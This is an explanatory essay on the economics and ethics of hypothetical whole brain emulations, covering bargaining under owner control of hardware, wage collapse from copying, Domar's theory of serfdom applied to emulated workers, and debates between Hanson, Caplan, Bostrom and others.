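# Power struggles and slavery among emulated minds in a competitive economy

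## What an emulated mind is and why it could be owned

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Its makers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model of its parts and their connections, and run the model on a computer. The emulation would remember the childhood of the person scanned (the original) and share their skills, opinions and grudges. Writers on the subject also call it an "upload" or an "em", and most treat it as a person.

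Nobody has emulated a human brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest piece of human brain that researchers had mapped synapse by synapse by September 2025 was about a cubic millimetre. Claims about how emulations would live are therefore arguments from economics, history and philosophy about something that may never exist.

The literature is small. The economist Robin Hanson set out the economics in an essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which he later expanded into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about competition among uploads in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman asked what copies could do if they were loyal enough to accept deletion for their group's aims. Eckersley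 and Sandberg (2014) argued that the dangers depend on whether anyone can keep the computers secure.

### Copying a mind without understanding it

In rough outline, researchers would first record activity in the living brain to learn how its cells respond. They would then preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace each neuron through the stack while people corrected its mistakes. Modellers would give every neuron and synapse a rule for how it responds to its inputs, tune the rules until the model matched the recordings, and connect the model to a real or virtual body. The slicing destroys the brain. A scan that leaves the original alive is conceivable, but Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, saw no technology for it on the horizon.

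Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting software. A programmer who moves an old program to a new machine has to know what each instruction in the old language does, but not how the whole program works. Similarly, someone with a good enough model of each small brain unit and a map of their connections could run the brain without the theory of memory or judgement that designing a mind from scratch would require.

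Researchers disagree about how much less understanding this takes. The standard roadmap for the method is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). According to a summary of it at Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009), a model at the level of molecules needs huge amounts of simple data and computing power, while a coarser model needs less of both but more knowledge of how the brain works. Nobody yet knows which level is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that modulate neurons among the details that may matter, and they consider inferring what a neuron does from its structure an unsolved problem.

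Emulating a person is different from imitating them. A language model trained on someone's diary could write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event, or report that it didn't, because it reproduces the causes of the person's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

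Someone who copies a mind without understanding it gets the original's pride and fear of death along with the professional skills, which is a problem for anyone hoping to own emulations. An engineer who understood minds might instead build a worker with no wish to be free. Hanson assumes that owners could make only a limited set of tweaks, though they could still choose whom to scan.

### What control of the hardware does to bargaining

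Workers get good terms when they can afford to refuse bad ones. In the simplest version of the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining, each side ends up with its fallback (what it would have without a deal) plus half of whatever the deal adds:

worker's share = worker's fallback + ½ × (value of the work − both fallbacks)

In a hypothetical case, a job yields 100 after paying for hardware, energy, cooling and maintenance. A free worker could get 60 elsewhere, and the employer could get 20 from the position without her. Hiring her therefore adds 20 to what the two would get separately, and if they split that evenly, she ends up with 70.

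Now suppose that the worker is an emulation on a computer that the employer controls. Its fallback is being switched off, which it values at 0. The employer's fallback is to start a replacement from a saved copy and get 95. The deal adds 5, and the emulation gets half of that, 2.5. Now suppose the employer can also credibly threaten suffering that the emulation rates 50 below being switched off. The emulation's fallback drops to −50, the deal adds 55, and the emulation settles for −22.5, which is worse for it than not running at all.

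The model is crude, but most of what software allows shifts one of those two fallbacks.

Copying raises the employer's bargaining power. A technician reads out the state of one emulation and writes it into fresh hardware, creating a second person with identical memories. The two then diverge as their experiences differ. The new one needs no upbringing or training. A surgeon with a rare skill can demand high pay today because the hospital can't quickly find another, but a hospital with a copy of her would already have a replacement. The remaining obstacle is that an exact copy has the same objections, so if the first refuses, the second probably will too.

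A snapshot is a saved state of an emulation from which any number of identical copies can start. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to store one at least every five minutes of experienced time. For an emulation that keeps its own snapshots, this comes close to immortality. An employer who holds them can use them to get around a refusal, by restoring the snapshot and trying a different offer, lie or threat until one works. The employer learns from each attempt, while the restored emulation remembers none of them. In 1994 Hanson described how experimenters could combine drugs or torture with reruns from the same starting point to change what an emulation values. He did not advocate this, and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thought that someone somewhere would do it if it worked.

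Hanson assumes that hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed, from about a million times slower than a human brain to a million times faster. An emulation short of money could therefore save by running slowly, which protects it as long as it sets its own speed. An employer who sets the speed decides how long each emulation has to think. If a reply is due in an hour, negotiators running at a thousand times human speed have about six weeks to consider it, while an emulation slowed to a thousandth of human speed has less than four seconds. Speed also makes punishment quicker, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would go through a year alone in an empty room in less than nine hours, although that year would cost about as much to run as at any other speed.

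A strike works because the employer loses money while the workers hold out. An employer who can pause an emulated mind that goes on strike pays only to store it, and gives its work to a more compliant copy. The striker can't hold out, because no time passes for it while it is paused. When it wakes, the dispute is over and it has lost its job.

Deleting an emulation resembles killing it, but an employer who has a recent snapshot loses only what the emulation has learned since. Hanson expects that emulations would usually have a right to suicide, which in the example above would raise the fallback from −50 back to 0. But this right offers very little protection if the employer can restart the emulation from yesterday's snapshot.

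The most complete control over an emulation is control of what it perceives. Whoever runs the computer supplies everything the emulation sees and hears, so it can't check whether its wages exist, whether its lawyer is real, or whether other emulations have agreed to refuse the same job. In Hanson's scenario, emulations consent to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, and the suspicion of being in one keeps them loyal in unusual situations. If an owner ran such simulations without consent, the same suspicion would discourage emulations from trying to escape, because any chance to escape might be a test. Outsiders would also find abuse hard to notice because, as Hanson pointed out, a tortured upload carries no direct physical evidence of it.

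Anders Sandberg observes in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that anybody with access to the system can erase or alter the emulated people on it, and that their survival depends on hardware they may not control. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, builds on this with the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. By that standard, an emulation on someone else's machine is about as vulnerable as a small child, but it has an adult's mind and may never outgrow the condition. Chomanski adds that vulnerability comes in degrees and falls as the number of independent suppliers rises. An emulation that owned its computer, or could move among many competing hosts, would be far less vulnerable. Even a captive emulation has some bargaining power,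 because its owner still wants careful work from a mind that the owner doesn't understand.

### Poverty, ownership and political domination

Arguments about emulations often slide between these three conditions, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A poor emulation earns a subsistence wage, which just covers its running cost. Hanson predicts that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. He points out that this poverty need not involve hunger, sickness or grime. A poor emulation might still be able to choose its employer, sue and quit.

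In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, and a slave as someone for whom another person holds all three. In full-control slavery, the owner uses them together, as on a galley or in a mine. Other owners left slaves some discretion over their work and some income, and a few of those slaves eventually bought their freedom. Because ownership is about who decides, an owned emulation could be materially better off than a free one.

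A politically dominated emulation lives under rulers whose decisions it cannot contest, even if it is neither poor nor owned. For example, it could be well paid and have its own hardware, but live in a city where a single copy family, meaning all the emulations descended from one scanned person, holds every office. Rich people can be dominated too. Hanson expects biological humans to live comfortably on their investments in an economy that emulations run. The economist Bryan Caplan, criticising Hanson's book at Econlib (2016), replied that people that wealthy would ultimately be in charge, as shareholders are. He may be right, but shareholders stay in charge only as long as somebody enforces their ownership rights.

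The usual test of whether a worker is badly paid or owned is whether she can quit. Hanson uses this test, arguing that the harder it is to change jobs, the closer the arrangement comes to slavery. For an emulation, quitting means moving its data to another machine, so the old employer has to send the data and keep no copy. If the employer keeps a snapshot, a second person with the same memories up to the departure remains with the old employer.

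The law could also mistakenly make emulated minds property, even if nobody intended to revive slavery. Files and servers have owners, and a court that considered only that ownership would make the emulated person property too. Caplan thinks this is likely because most humans, and therefore their legal systems, would not see emulations as human. Hanson warned against it in 1994 on practical grounds, because slaves and other sharply segregated classes have a history of revolt.

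### Is the copy the same person, and can it suffer?

Suppose an employer deletes an emulation at five o'clock and restarts it from a snapshot taken at nine that morning. This could count as a death or only as the loss of a day.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known argument for the milder answer. Parfit described psychological continuity as overlapping chains of memory, intention and character with the right kind of cause. One person can be continuous in this way with two later people but cannot be identical to both, since they are two different people. Parfit concluded that continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. On this view, the nine o'clock snapshot preserves nearly everything that matters.

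Chalmers sets out an argument against the view that a person survives destructive uploading. Imagine that a harmless scan of Dave produces DigiDave, while the biological Dave goes home. It seems natural that the biological one keeps the house and the friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original lives, why would destroying the original make him Dave? One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, but then your survival depends on whether somebody else exists. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but admits he would hesitate to try it.

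Whether emulations believe that a copy is the same person will affect how they behave. Those who think a copy is a different person will fear deletion, while those who expect to wake up from a saved snapshot will fear it much less. Hanson expects competition to favour the second group, who would regard losing a short-lived copy much as others regard forgetting a party because they were drunk. Whether copies are the same person also matters for consent. Every copy remembers signing the contract that the original signed before the scan, but if copies are new people, someone else signed it for them.

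The bargaining problem arises whether or not an emulation can suffer, because a faithful emulation would plead, resist and sabotage as its original would. Whether it can suffer does affect how great a wrong its owner is doing.

Caplan asked at Econlib (2016) why "mere simulations" would be conscious at all, without elaborating. Chalmers gives a reason to think they would be. Suppose a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with devices that behave identically, so the person's behaviour never changes. If this made consciousness disappear, it would have to vanish at a single neuron or fade away while the person sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Both seem less plausible than consciousness remaining. The argument assumes that a computer can duplicate everything relevant that a neuron does. Chomanski cites an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, that consciousness might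 depend on the particular way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model that leaves this out might feel nothing.

Sandberg's paper proposed a principle of analogy for how to act while the dispute stays open: people should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the brain it came from, and treat it accordingly. He told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that there will probably be no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so the sensible policy is "better safe than sorry". His cases were mostly laboratory animals, for which the policy is easy to follow. Giving emulated mice virtual painkillers would prevent real pain if they can feel, and would waste little if they can't. With emulated humans the possible harm is much greater, since one mistake could be copied a million times, but precaution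 would also require much more. It would mean giving wages, legal rights and perhaps votes to software that may feel nothing, and people who stand to lose money by this will find Caplan's doubt attractive.

In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan predicts that humans would treat emulations worse than they treat animals, and more like characters in video games. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously think that they lack consciousness. The two are imagining different first encounters. With gradual replacement, people would know emulations as family members. But most of this literature expects emulations to be made by slicing and scanning brains, and many of the resulting copies would work in data centres where no relative ever sees them.

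## How copying drives wages down to the cost of running

How many emulations end up in those data centres depends on when people stop making copies. Hanson considered this question in 1994 using the example of an emulated contract lawyer whom somebody offers to pay to copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson supposes at first that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living. She agrees if the copy could earn enough as a lawyer to cover the lowest standard of living she would accept.

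A copy can get started on a loan. If lawyers earn more than that minimum, a lender can pay for the hardware and collect repayments out of the difference. The lawyer may enjoy the company of her copies or resent them as competitors, which changes the income below which she would refuse to make more. She keeps making copies until the wage falls to that level. By then more contract lawyers are working than ever before, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of those working are copies of her.

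Copying would still drive wages down if most emulations refused to take part. It takes only a few willing ones, by which Hanson means enough that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting at Econlib, asked why emulations would want there to be as many emulations as possible. They wouldn't have to want that, because the lender wants a return, the lawyer finds the copy's life acceptable, and neither has to compensate other workers for the slight fall in their wages. Human parents don't compensate other workers either, but raising a child takes far longer than copying a lawyer.

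In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divided the resulting wage into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job. If a million copies split the cost of training one surgeon, each copy's wage includes only a millionth of that cost. Copying also removes most of the premium that surgeons now earn for rare ability. In a passage of his book that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson says employers would hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do today, because lawyers would no longer cost more. He estimates that scans of about 1,000 people, plus 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, would make competition strong enough to produce these effects.

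### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Let N0 be the number of emulations at work before mass copying starts, and N the number later on. Suppose that running each one costs 10 and that

wage = 100 × (N/N0)^(−1/2)

| N/N0 | Wage of each | Total wages (× N0) | Left after running costs (× N0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 160 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 250 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |

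Making another copy is profitable as long as the wage exceeds the running cost of 10, so copying stops at N = 100 × N0. Each copy then earns a tenth of the old wage, and total wages are ten times higher.

The square root comes from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for how an economy turns labour and capital into output: output = A × L^a × K^b, where A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that a competitive wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Here, that is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Setting a to ½ and holding technology and capital fixed gives the wage in the example.

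Under the formula, wages can also rise while the population grows, because better technology or more capital raises what each worker adds. With emulations, the gain wouldn't last. If b is also ½ and capital quadruples, the wage in the last row of the table doubles to 20. Copying then becomes profitable again and continues until there are 400 × N0 workers earning 10 each.

With both exponents at ½, workers get half the output and the owners of everything else get the other half. In the example, the owners' income rises tenfold, from 100 × N0 to 1,000 × N0. Total wages rise just as much, but all of them go to running costs, which are income for whoever supplies the hardware, energy and cooling. Competition among hardware makers would probably limit their profits. The more lasting gains should go to people who own things factories can't make more of, such as land in the right places, and to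 those who lent money for the copies.

Hanson concludes that an ordinary person who owned a bit of everything, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, could stop working and still get richer. Someone whose only asset is the ability to work would be ruined unless charity made up the loss. Caplan disputes much else in Hanson's scenario but accepts this part. He reported at Econlib that they almost completely agreed that intelligent machines would push wages down to subsistence for both humans and robots, while humans would still consume well above that level.

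### How copying changes what emulations want

The example assumed that emulations would work for wages that only cover their running cost, which few capable people today would accept. Hanson says that if this attitude didn't change, copying would stop once wages fell to a "values limit", the wage below which almost no capable emulation would think another copy worth making.

He doesn't expect that limit to hold. Suppose one lawyer will make copies for as little as 12, while all the others refuse to for less than 30. Copying would stop at about 11 × N0 without her, but with her it continues to about 69 × N0, and all the extra lawyers are her copies. They make up more than four-fifths of the profession even if none of the others quits. The typical lawyer is now someone who thinks 12 is enough for a life worth living, though nobody has changed their mind about that.

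This kind of selection also works on biological humans, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century and is still a tiny minority. The population of emulations could grow as fast as factories can build hardware. Copies would also start with exactly the values of the person copied, while human children often reject their parents' values.

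Investors would speed this up. Lenders deciding whom to copy would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because those people would be most likely to repay. Much of the selection would therefore happen before the first copy was running. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job. The longer politics delayed the technology, the cheaper copying would be when it arrived, and the bigger the head start the first people scanned would have.

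Caplan argued at Econlib that the people chosen would be "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the best evidence is the most productive people alive today, and that the ones he knows are nothing like robots. This is a fair point about productivity, but a lender also wants workers who will accept very little pay, and today's most productive people are usually well paid. Nobody has measured how many of them would do the same work for bare subsistence.

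According to Hanson, selection would favour lineages that get the best long-term return on everything they spend, including what they spend on leisure. Lineages that are reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and so eventually would those that copy recklessly because they like having many copies. The winners would drop "frills" that don't pay for themselves but keep rest that improves the next day's work. They therefore wouldn't live in the greatest possible poverty. Hanson also measures wages per unit of work done, so a quick worker who takes breaks can undercut a slow one who never stops.

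Attitudes to deletion would come under the same pressure. An emulation that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen needs hardware for the whole day. A copy that starts fresh, works for eight hours and ends needs a third as much, and io9 quotes Hanson as calling this "such a huge savings" that most workers would be of the short-lived kind. An emulation that refuses to be one of them is in the position of the lawyers who hold out for 30 when someone else will take 12. The same goes for risky ventures. If nine copies out of ten go broke and lose their hardware, but the tenth earns twenty times what each of them cost, the venture doubles the family's money on average. Families that can't bear the nine deletions will pass it up. (Whether somebody who works to avoid deletion works freely is a separate question.)

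Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* draws a bleaker conclusion from this reasoning. Music, humour, play and romance take time and energy, and Bostrom suggests that evolution may have favoured some of them because they are hard-to-fake signs of fitness and intelligence. If employers and partners could test those qualities directly, the display would be wasted effort, and minds that skipped it would outcompete the rest. In one of his scenarios, uploads hand over increasing amounts of their thinking to specialised modules that do it better, eventually becoming highly productive but perhaps no longer conscious. He thinks that only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could reliably steer evolution away from such outcomes.

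Hanson and Bostrom agree on how copying lowers wages but differ over how much of what people value is also useful. Hanson expects emulations to stay recognisably human, largely because he assumes that nobody will understand minds well enough to rearrange them. Bostrom's modules require such rearrangement, so his darkest scenario belongs to a later stage of the technology, which Hanson's scenario mostly leaves out.

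### When machines raise wages and when they lower them

Wages have risen over the two centuries that machines have been taking over people's work. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a model in which wages first rise in this way and later collapse. In the model, each job makes the others more valuable. For example, an engineer is worth more to a firm whose accounts are in order, whether a person or a machine does them. A machine that takes over a job therefore replaces one worker but makes the others more valuable. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, so the gain to other workers outweighs the loss from replacement, and wages rise along with output per person.

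The balance changes once machines that can do anything a human worker does become cheap enough to buy. Investors then keep adding them until a worker's wage equals the yearly cost of owning the hardware:

wage = price of hardware × (interest rate + rate at which that price is falling)

The second term is there because a computer bought today will be worth less next year. Apart from energy, this is the same as the lawyer's running cost, derived differently. If interest rates stay constant and hardware prices halve every two years, wages halve every two years too. An emulation can live on those wages because its upkeep gets cheaper at the same rate, but a biological human can't, because food and housing don't get cheaper that fast.

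Hanson used numbers he considered cautious. He set the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for ordinary computers and 0.5 for other capital, and assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year and computer prices halve every two years. The model economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year without machine intelligence, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 per cent a year with it, doubling every 18 months. In the model, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, faster than output, so output per worker keeps falling.

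Humans might keep some jobs, for example because rich people like having a real person wait on them. If the exponent for human labour falls to 0.05 instead of zero, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it, but this would not help the emulations.

The wage is the same whether emulations are free and paying off loans or owned as property. Investors earn the same return in both cases, so we can't tell from low wages alone whether emulations would be owned.

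The model is a sketch. It assumes that new capital is available instantly and never wears out, and a small change can transform its results. When Hanson let technology improve with experience, lowering the exponent for human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth no longer settled at any steady rate. He also mentioned his projection from historical trends that the world economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. He said that date was very uncertain, and in 2026 the world economy is growing nowhere near that fast.

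### Could emulations keep their wages up?

A copy family could try to keep wages above running cost by limiting its own numbers. In the worked example, a single family that supplied every worker would do best with 25 × N0 copies. Each copy would then earn 20, twice its running cost, and the family's total earnings after running costs would peak at 250 × N0. But one more copy would still earn almost 20 and cost only 10 to run, so everyone outside the family has a reason to add one. In the usual textbook model of a few rival sellers who each choose how much to supply, two such families would bring the wage down to about 13.3, and ten would bring it down to about 10.5.

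Hanson expects families to coordinate on pay, partly to recover the cost of training, much as a software company charges more than it costs to make another copy. Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best* estimates how much this could earn them. Under the harshest competition, the best family in a trade can charge extra only for how much it outperforms the second best. Hanson uses the spread of wages today to put that gap at a little over 3 per cent, enough to give each worker about 20 more minutes of leisure a day. If the two best families cooperated, the best could take 30 extra minutes and the second best 10.

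A commenter at Overcoming Bias thought even this too hopeful. A copy that will be deleted unless it accepts a lower wage than its family allows has nothing to lose by breaking the family's contract, and one defector willing to be copied is enough to destroy the margin. Hanson replied that families which can't enforce such contracts never recover what they spend on training and marketing, so they go bankrupt and disappear. That explains why the surviving families would be good at enforcement, if enforcement is possible, but not how they would do it. A family that could reliably stop its members from underbidding would need to decide which of them run and on what terms, and the commenter asked which copy would then be the "slavemaster". A reader in the same discussion doubted that a family would spend its surplus on its workers' leisure at all. Hanson answered that an organisation controlled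 by its members has its best chance of working when they are so alike. The reader replied that their interests could still diverge. When a family needs a new skill, it may be cheapest to train one member, switch off the rest and copy the trained one, but members with an equal say and an ordinary fear of death would vote against that.

Governments could tax copies instead. In the example, a tax of 10 per copy raises the cost of keeping one from 10 to 20, so copying stops at 25 × N0 and the wage is 20. The copies are no better off, because the tax takes half their wage. The government collects 250 × N0. The owners of everything else make 500 × N0, which is half of what they would make without the tax but five times what they made before copying began. Hanson prefers a tax to a ban because it leaves enough to compensate the people whose wages collapse. He admits in a footnote that, counted per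 copy, it taxes the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

A cap on numbers would do more for the emulations. If the law allowed only 25 × N0 copies, each would earn 20 and could keep it if it didn't have to rent its permit. But every employer could save money by running an illegal copy. Hanson thinks limits on copying would require strong global coordination and surveillance, which he considers hard to manage. He told io9 that minimum wages would tempt people to evade them with hidden copies of themselves, and that the places with the fewest restrictions would soon dominate the world. A minimum wage also widens the gap between what an emulation costs to hire and what it costs to run, which makes owning one more attractive.

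Employers might also pay more for variety. Hanson concedes that members of a large family think too much alike to do well in trades that depend on creativity. A million copies of one lawyer might all miss the same loophole. In Cato Unbound's *Sure, I Can Make a Bet* (2011), the economic historian Gregory Clark made a related point about ordinary population growth. If existing knowledge allows only so many discoveries, doubling the number of people looking for them just duplicates effort. This would presumably be worse if the searchers were identical. An unusual mind could be worth scanning even if it were less productive than the leading families, but its wage would be safe only until somebody copied it too. A trade that needed 500 different kinds of mind could fill up with copies of 500 people, so the need for variety would create more families but barely raise what each member earns.

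### Doubts about an economy that doubles every month

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson goes well beyond his formal model and estimates a doubling time of one month. Caplan quotes his two main arguments at Econlib. The first starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. The second extrapolates from past growth. Farming brought much faster growth than foraging, and industry much faster growth than farming, so another jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week and a month.

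Caplan calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He lists obstacles such as zoning, natural resources, suitable locations and any crucial task that emulations turn out to do badly, which humans would have to do at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate, and puts the chance that they would lead to monthly doubling at one in a million, which he considers generous. Hanson replies, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* and elsewhere, that growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice, and that someone could have listed obstacles before each jump. Caplan answers at Econlib that an economy that keeps doubling every month has to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not just the first few.

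Caplan's argument is the stronger one here. Two earlier jumps are a weak basis for a forecast, and the printer calculation relies on a guess about the time needed for the components the printer can't make, which are the most likely bottleneck. But his case against monthly doubling is weaker against Hanson's figure of 18 months, and he hardly argues for his stronger claim that the economy will never double even in a year.

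Slow growth wouldn't keep wages above the cost of running an emulation. If factories, land and raw materials expand slowly while people can still make copies quickly, each extra copy adds less to output, and wages fall to that cost with fewer workers employed. If a shortage of chips or electricity makes computers scarce, there will be fewer emulations and each will produce more. But they would have to bid against each other for computers, and rent would rise until it absorbed their extra earnings, so only emulations that owned hardware would benefit from the shortage.

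## When owning a worker pays more than hiring one

An owner can profit from an emulation while wages are higher than the cost of running it, because the owner keeps the difference. Once copying has pushed wages down to that cost, an employer gains little by owning an emulation, because hiring a free one costs hardly any more. The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, used the same comparison to explain why landowners in some countries turned free peasants into serfs. He used "serfdom" and "slavery" interchangeably.

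### Free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work

Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars. The government couldn't raise enough tax to pay its soldiers, so it gave them estates to live off. But an estate brings in little without workers, and peasants were leaving central Russia for the better soil that Moscow had conquered along the Volga. The soldiers had to compete for the peasants who remained, often against magnates who could offer better terms. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

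In the simplest version of Domar's model, land and labour are the only inputs, equally good land is available everywhere, and each extra worker adds as much to output as the one before. Suppose a peasant can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on free land and needs 40 to live. He won't work for anyone who pays less than 100, so a landowner who hires him makes nothing. Even if the government gives landowners all the land, they barely gain, because they still have to outbid each other for workers. But if the peasant can't leave, the landowner can leave him 40 sacks and take the other 60.

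Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together, though any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers. Russia after 1650 had plenty of land and landowners who didn't work, so its peasants weren't free. Where land is scarce, landowners can live on rent from free tenants. The rule is less strict if farmers also need capital and skill, because some of them can then hire workers at a profit. But as long as a good worker can save or borrow enough to start his own farm, there won't be many large estates.

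A country's government determines which two of the three it ends up with, but Domar didn't try to explain what governments do, and he admitted that this seriously weakened the model. Free land isn't enough to produce serfdom, since without government action it produces free farmers. It isn't necessary either, because serfdom came to Russian Ukraine in the eighteenth century, when free land was no longer available. He still expected serfdom and free land to go together more often than not. The American South fitted the model so easily that he wondered whether explaining it required a hypothesis at all, but he couldn't say why the North had used so few slaves.

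### The same calculation for emulations

Domar also worked out when a slave owner would rather have free workers. A free worker may produce more than a slave but also costs more, so the owner will free his slaves only if the extra output is worth more than the extra cost.

For emulations, let w be the market wage, c the running cost and m the yearly cost of monitoring and punishing a coerced worker. Let q be the output of a coerced emulation as a fraction of what a free one produces. If employers compete for workers, a free emulation's output is worth about w, which is also what it costs to hire, so the employer makes nothing extra. A coerced emulation produces q × w and costs c + m. Owning it therefore pays when

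q × w > c + m

With a running cost of 10 and monitoring and punishment at 5, the results are as follows. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Market wage | Owning pays if q is above | Owner's yearly gain if q = 0.5 | Owner's yearly gain if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 35 | 85 |
| 20 | 0.75 | −5 | 5 |
| 11 | 1.36 | −9.5 | −4 |

At a wage of 100, an owner profits even if a coerced emulation does only a sixth of a free one's work. At a wage of 11, the coerced emulation would have to do over a third more work than a free one for the owner to profit. The middle row shows the wage that a cap on copies, or a tax of 10 per copy, would produce in the earlier lawyer example. Either policy would make it profitable to own hidden emulations that work nearly as well as free ones.

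The condition leaves out the price of buying a slave. Domar pointed out that in a well-organised slave market, this price rises until it equals the present value of everything the slave will produce beyond his upkeep. Buyers then earn little more than ordinary interest and complain that slaves are expensive. The profit goes to those who breed slaves, and it lasts because people reproduce slowly.

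Copying removes that limit. Someone with a single usable snapshot could keep starting coerced emulations until adding another was no longer profitable. At q = 0.5, that happens when a free worker's output is worth 30. If a law had set a minimum wage of 100, free emulations would by then have lost their jobs to the hidden, coerced ones. But if free emulations may copy themselves and accept any wage, they will bring wages down to about 10, and owners of coerced emulations won't be able to compete.

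### Should wages be left to fall?

Hanson argues for this second outcome in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, an Overcoming Bias post that starts from economist Paul Krugman's 2006 account of Russian serfdom. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, Hanson expects many people to be tempted to copy ordinary emulations against their will into secret computers and torture them until they work. He thinks this would be very hard to detect without continually inspecting every object that might contain a computer. He therefore considers it far more robust to let wages fall to near subsistence, where there is much less to gain from enslaving emulations.

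The table supports his claim about the incentive. But this protection would leave free emulations with almost nothing above their running cost, while high wages could fund protection by inspectors. At a wage of 100, a tax of 9 on each worker would pay for one inspector for every eleven workers.

Whether inspections deter owners depends on how often inspectors find coerced emulations. If an owner gains 35 a year from each coerced emulation and has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it to the police, the fine must exceed 700 per emulation to deter the owner. That is seven years of a free worker's wages, which a court could plausibly collect. If the chance is one in a thousand, the fine must exceed 35,000 per emulation, which few owners of many copies could pay. Hanson's argument is therefore strong only if hidden computers are nearly impossible to find.

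Low wages might also fail to deter owners if coerced emulations worked harder than free ones. When the wage exactly equals the running cost, owning pays only if q is above 1 + m/c, which is 1.5 in the example. If software did the monitoring and m fell from 5 to 1, a q of just over 1.1 would be enough. Suppose that free emulations work ten hours a day and an owner can force fourteen equally good hours out of a captive. Then q is 1.4, and owning pays even at a wage of 11. But this advantage would disappear if some free emulations were willing to work fourteen hours for the same pay, as the selection for hard workers suggests they might be. (What determines q is a large question of its own, and emulations with rare training could sell for more than their running cost even when wages in general are low.)

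Some people would want to own an emulation even at a loss. Domar noted that owners might keep slaves long after slavery stopped being profitable, either for prestige or because a slave is more reliable than a hired man. In the example, an emulation kept as a victim or courtier, doing no useful work, costs 15 a year. At a wage of 11, this is only slightly more than hiring a free emulation, which could leave. Lower wages would not discourage such an owner, and as hardware gets cheaper, more people could afford to keep emulations this way.

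Owners would have the strongest motive to enslave emulations when the first ones started work, because few copies would exist and wages would be highest. They would also have the best opportunity then, since courts and legislatures would have had the least practice in protecting emulations. Domar warned that serfdom can last long after the free land that caused it has gone, so emulations enslaved while wages were high might stay enslaved after wages fell.

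He also gave a hopeful account of how slavery ends. In a crowded country without technical progress, wages fall until a free worker costs little more than a slave and causes less trouble. Landowners then do better by freeing their slaves and charging them rent. The owner of a data centre could do the same, charging freed emulations 10 a year for their hardware and saving the 5 spent on guarding them. Unlike a landowner, the data centre's owner could also delete the emulations and rent the hardware to someone else. An owner who had tortured them might prefer this, because freed emulations could tell others what happened.

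### Serfdom after the Black Death

The best-known evidence against Domar comes from western Europe. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed so many people that land became plentiful and labour scarce. On Domar's reasoning, landowners should have wanted serfdom back. But serfdom kept declining, and Domar conceded that his hypothesis did little to explain why.

He looked for an economic explanation in England and found only one candidate, a switch from crops to sheep, which need fewer workers. But English wool exports fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400, so he turned to a political explanation. The plague had presumably hit some estates harder than others, and landowners who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted to attract peasants from other estates. With their interests divided in this way, landowners couldn't jointly put pressure on the government.

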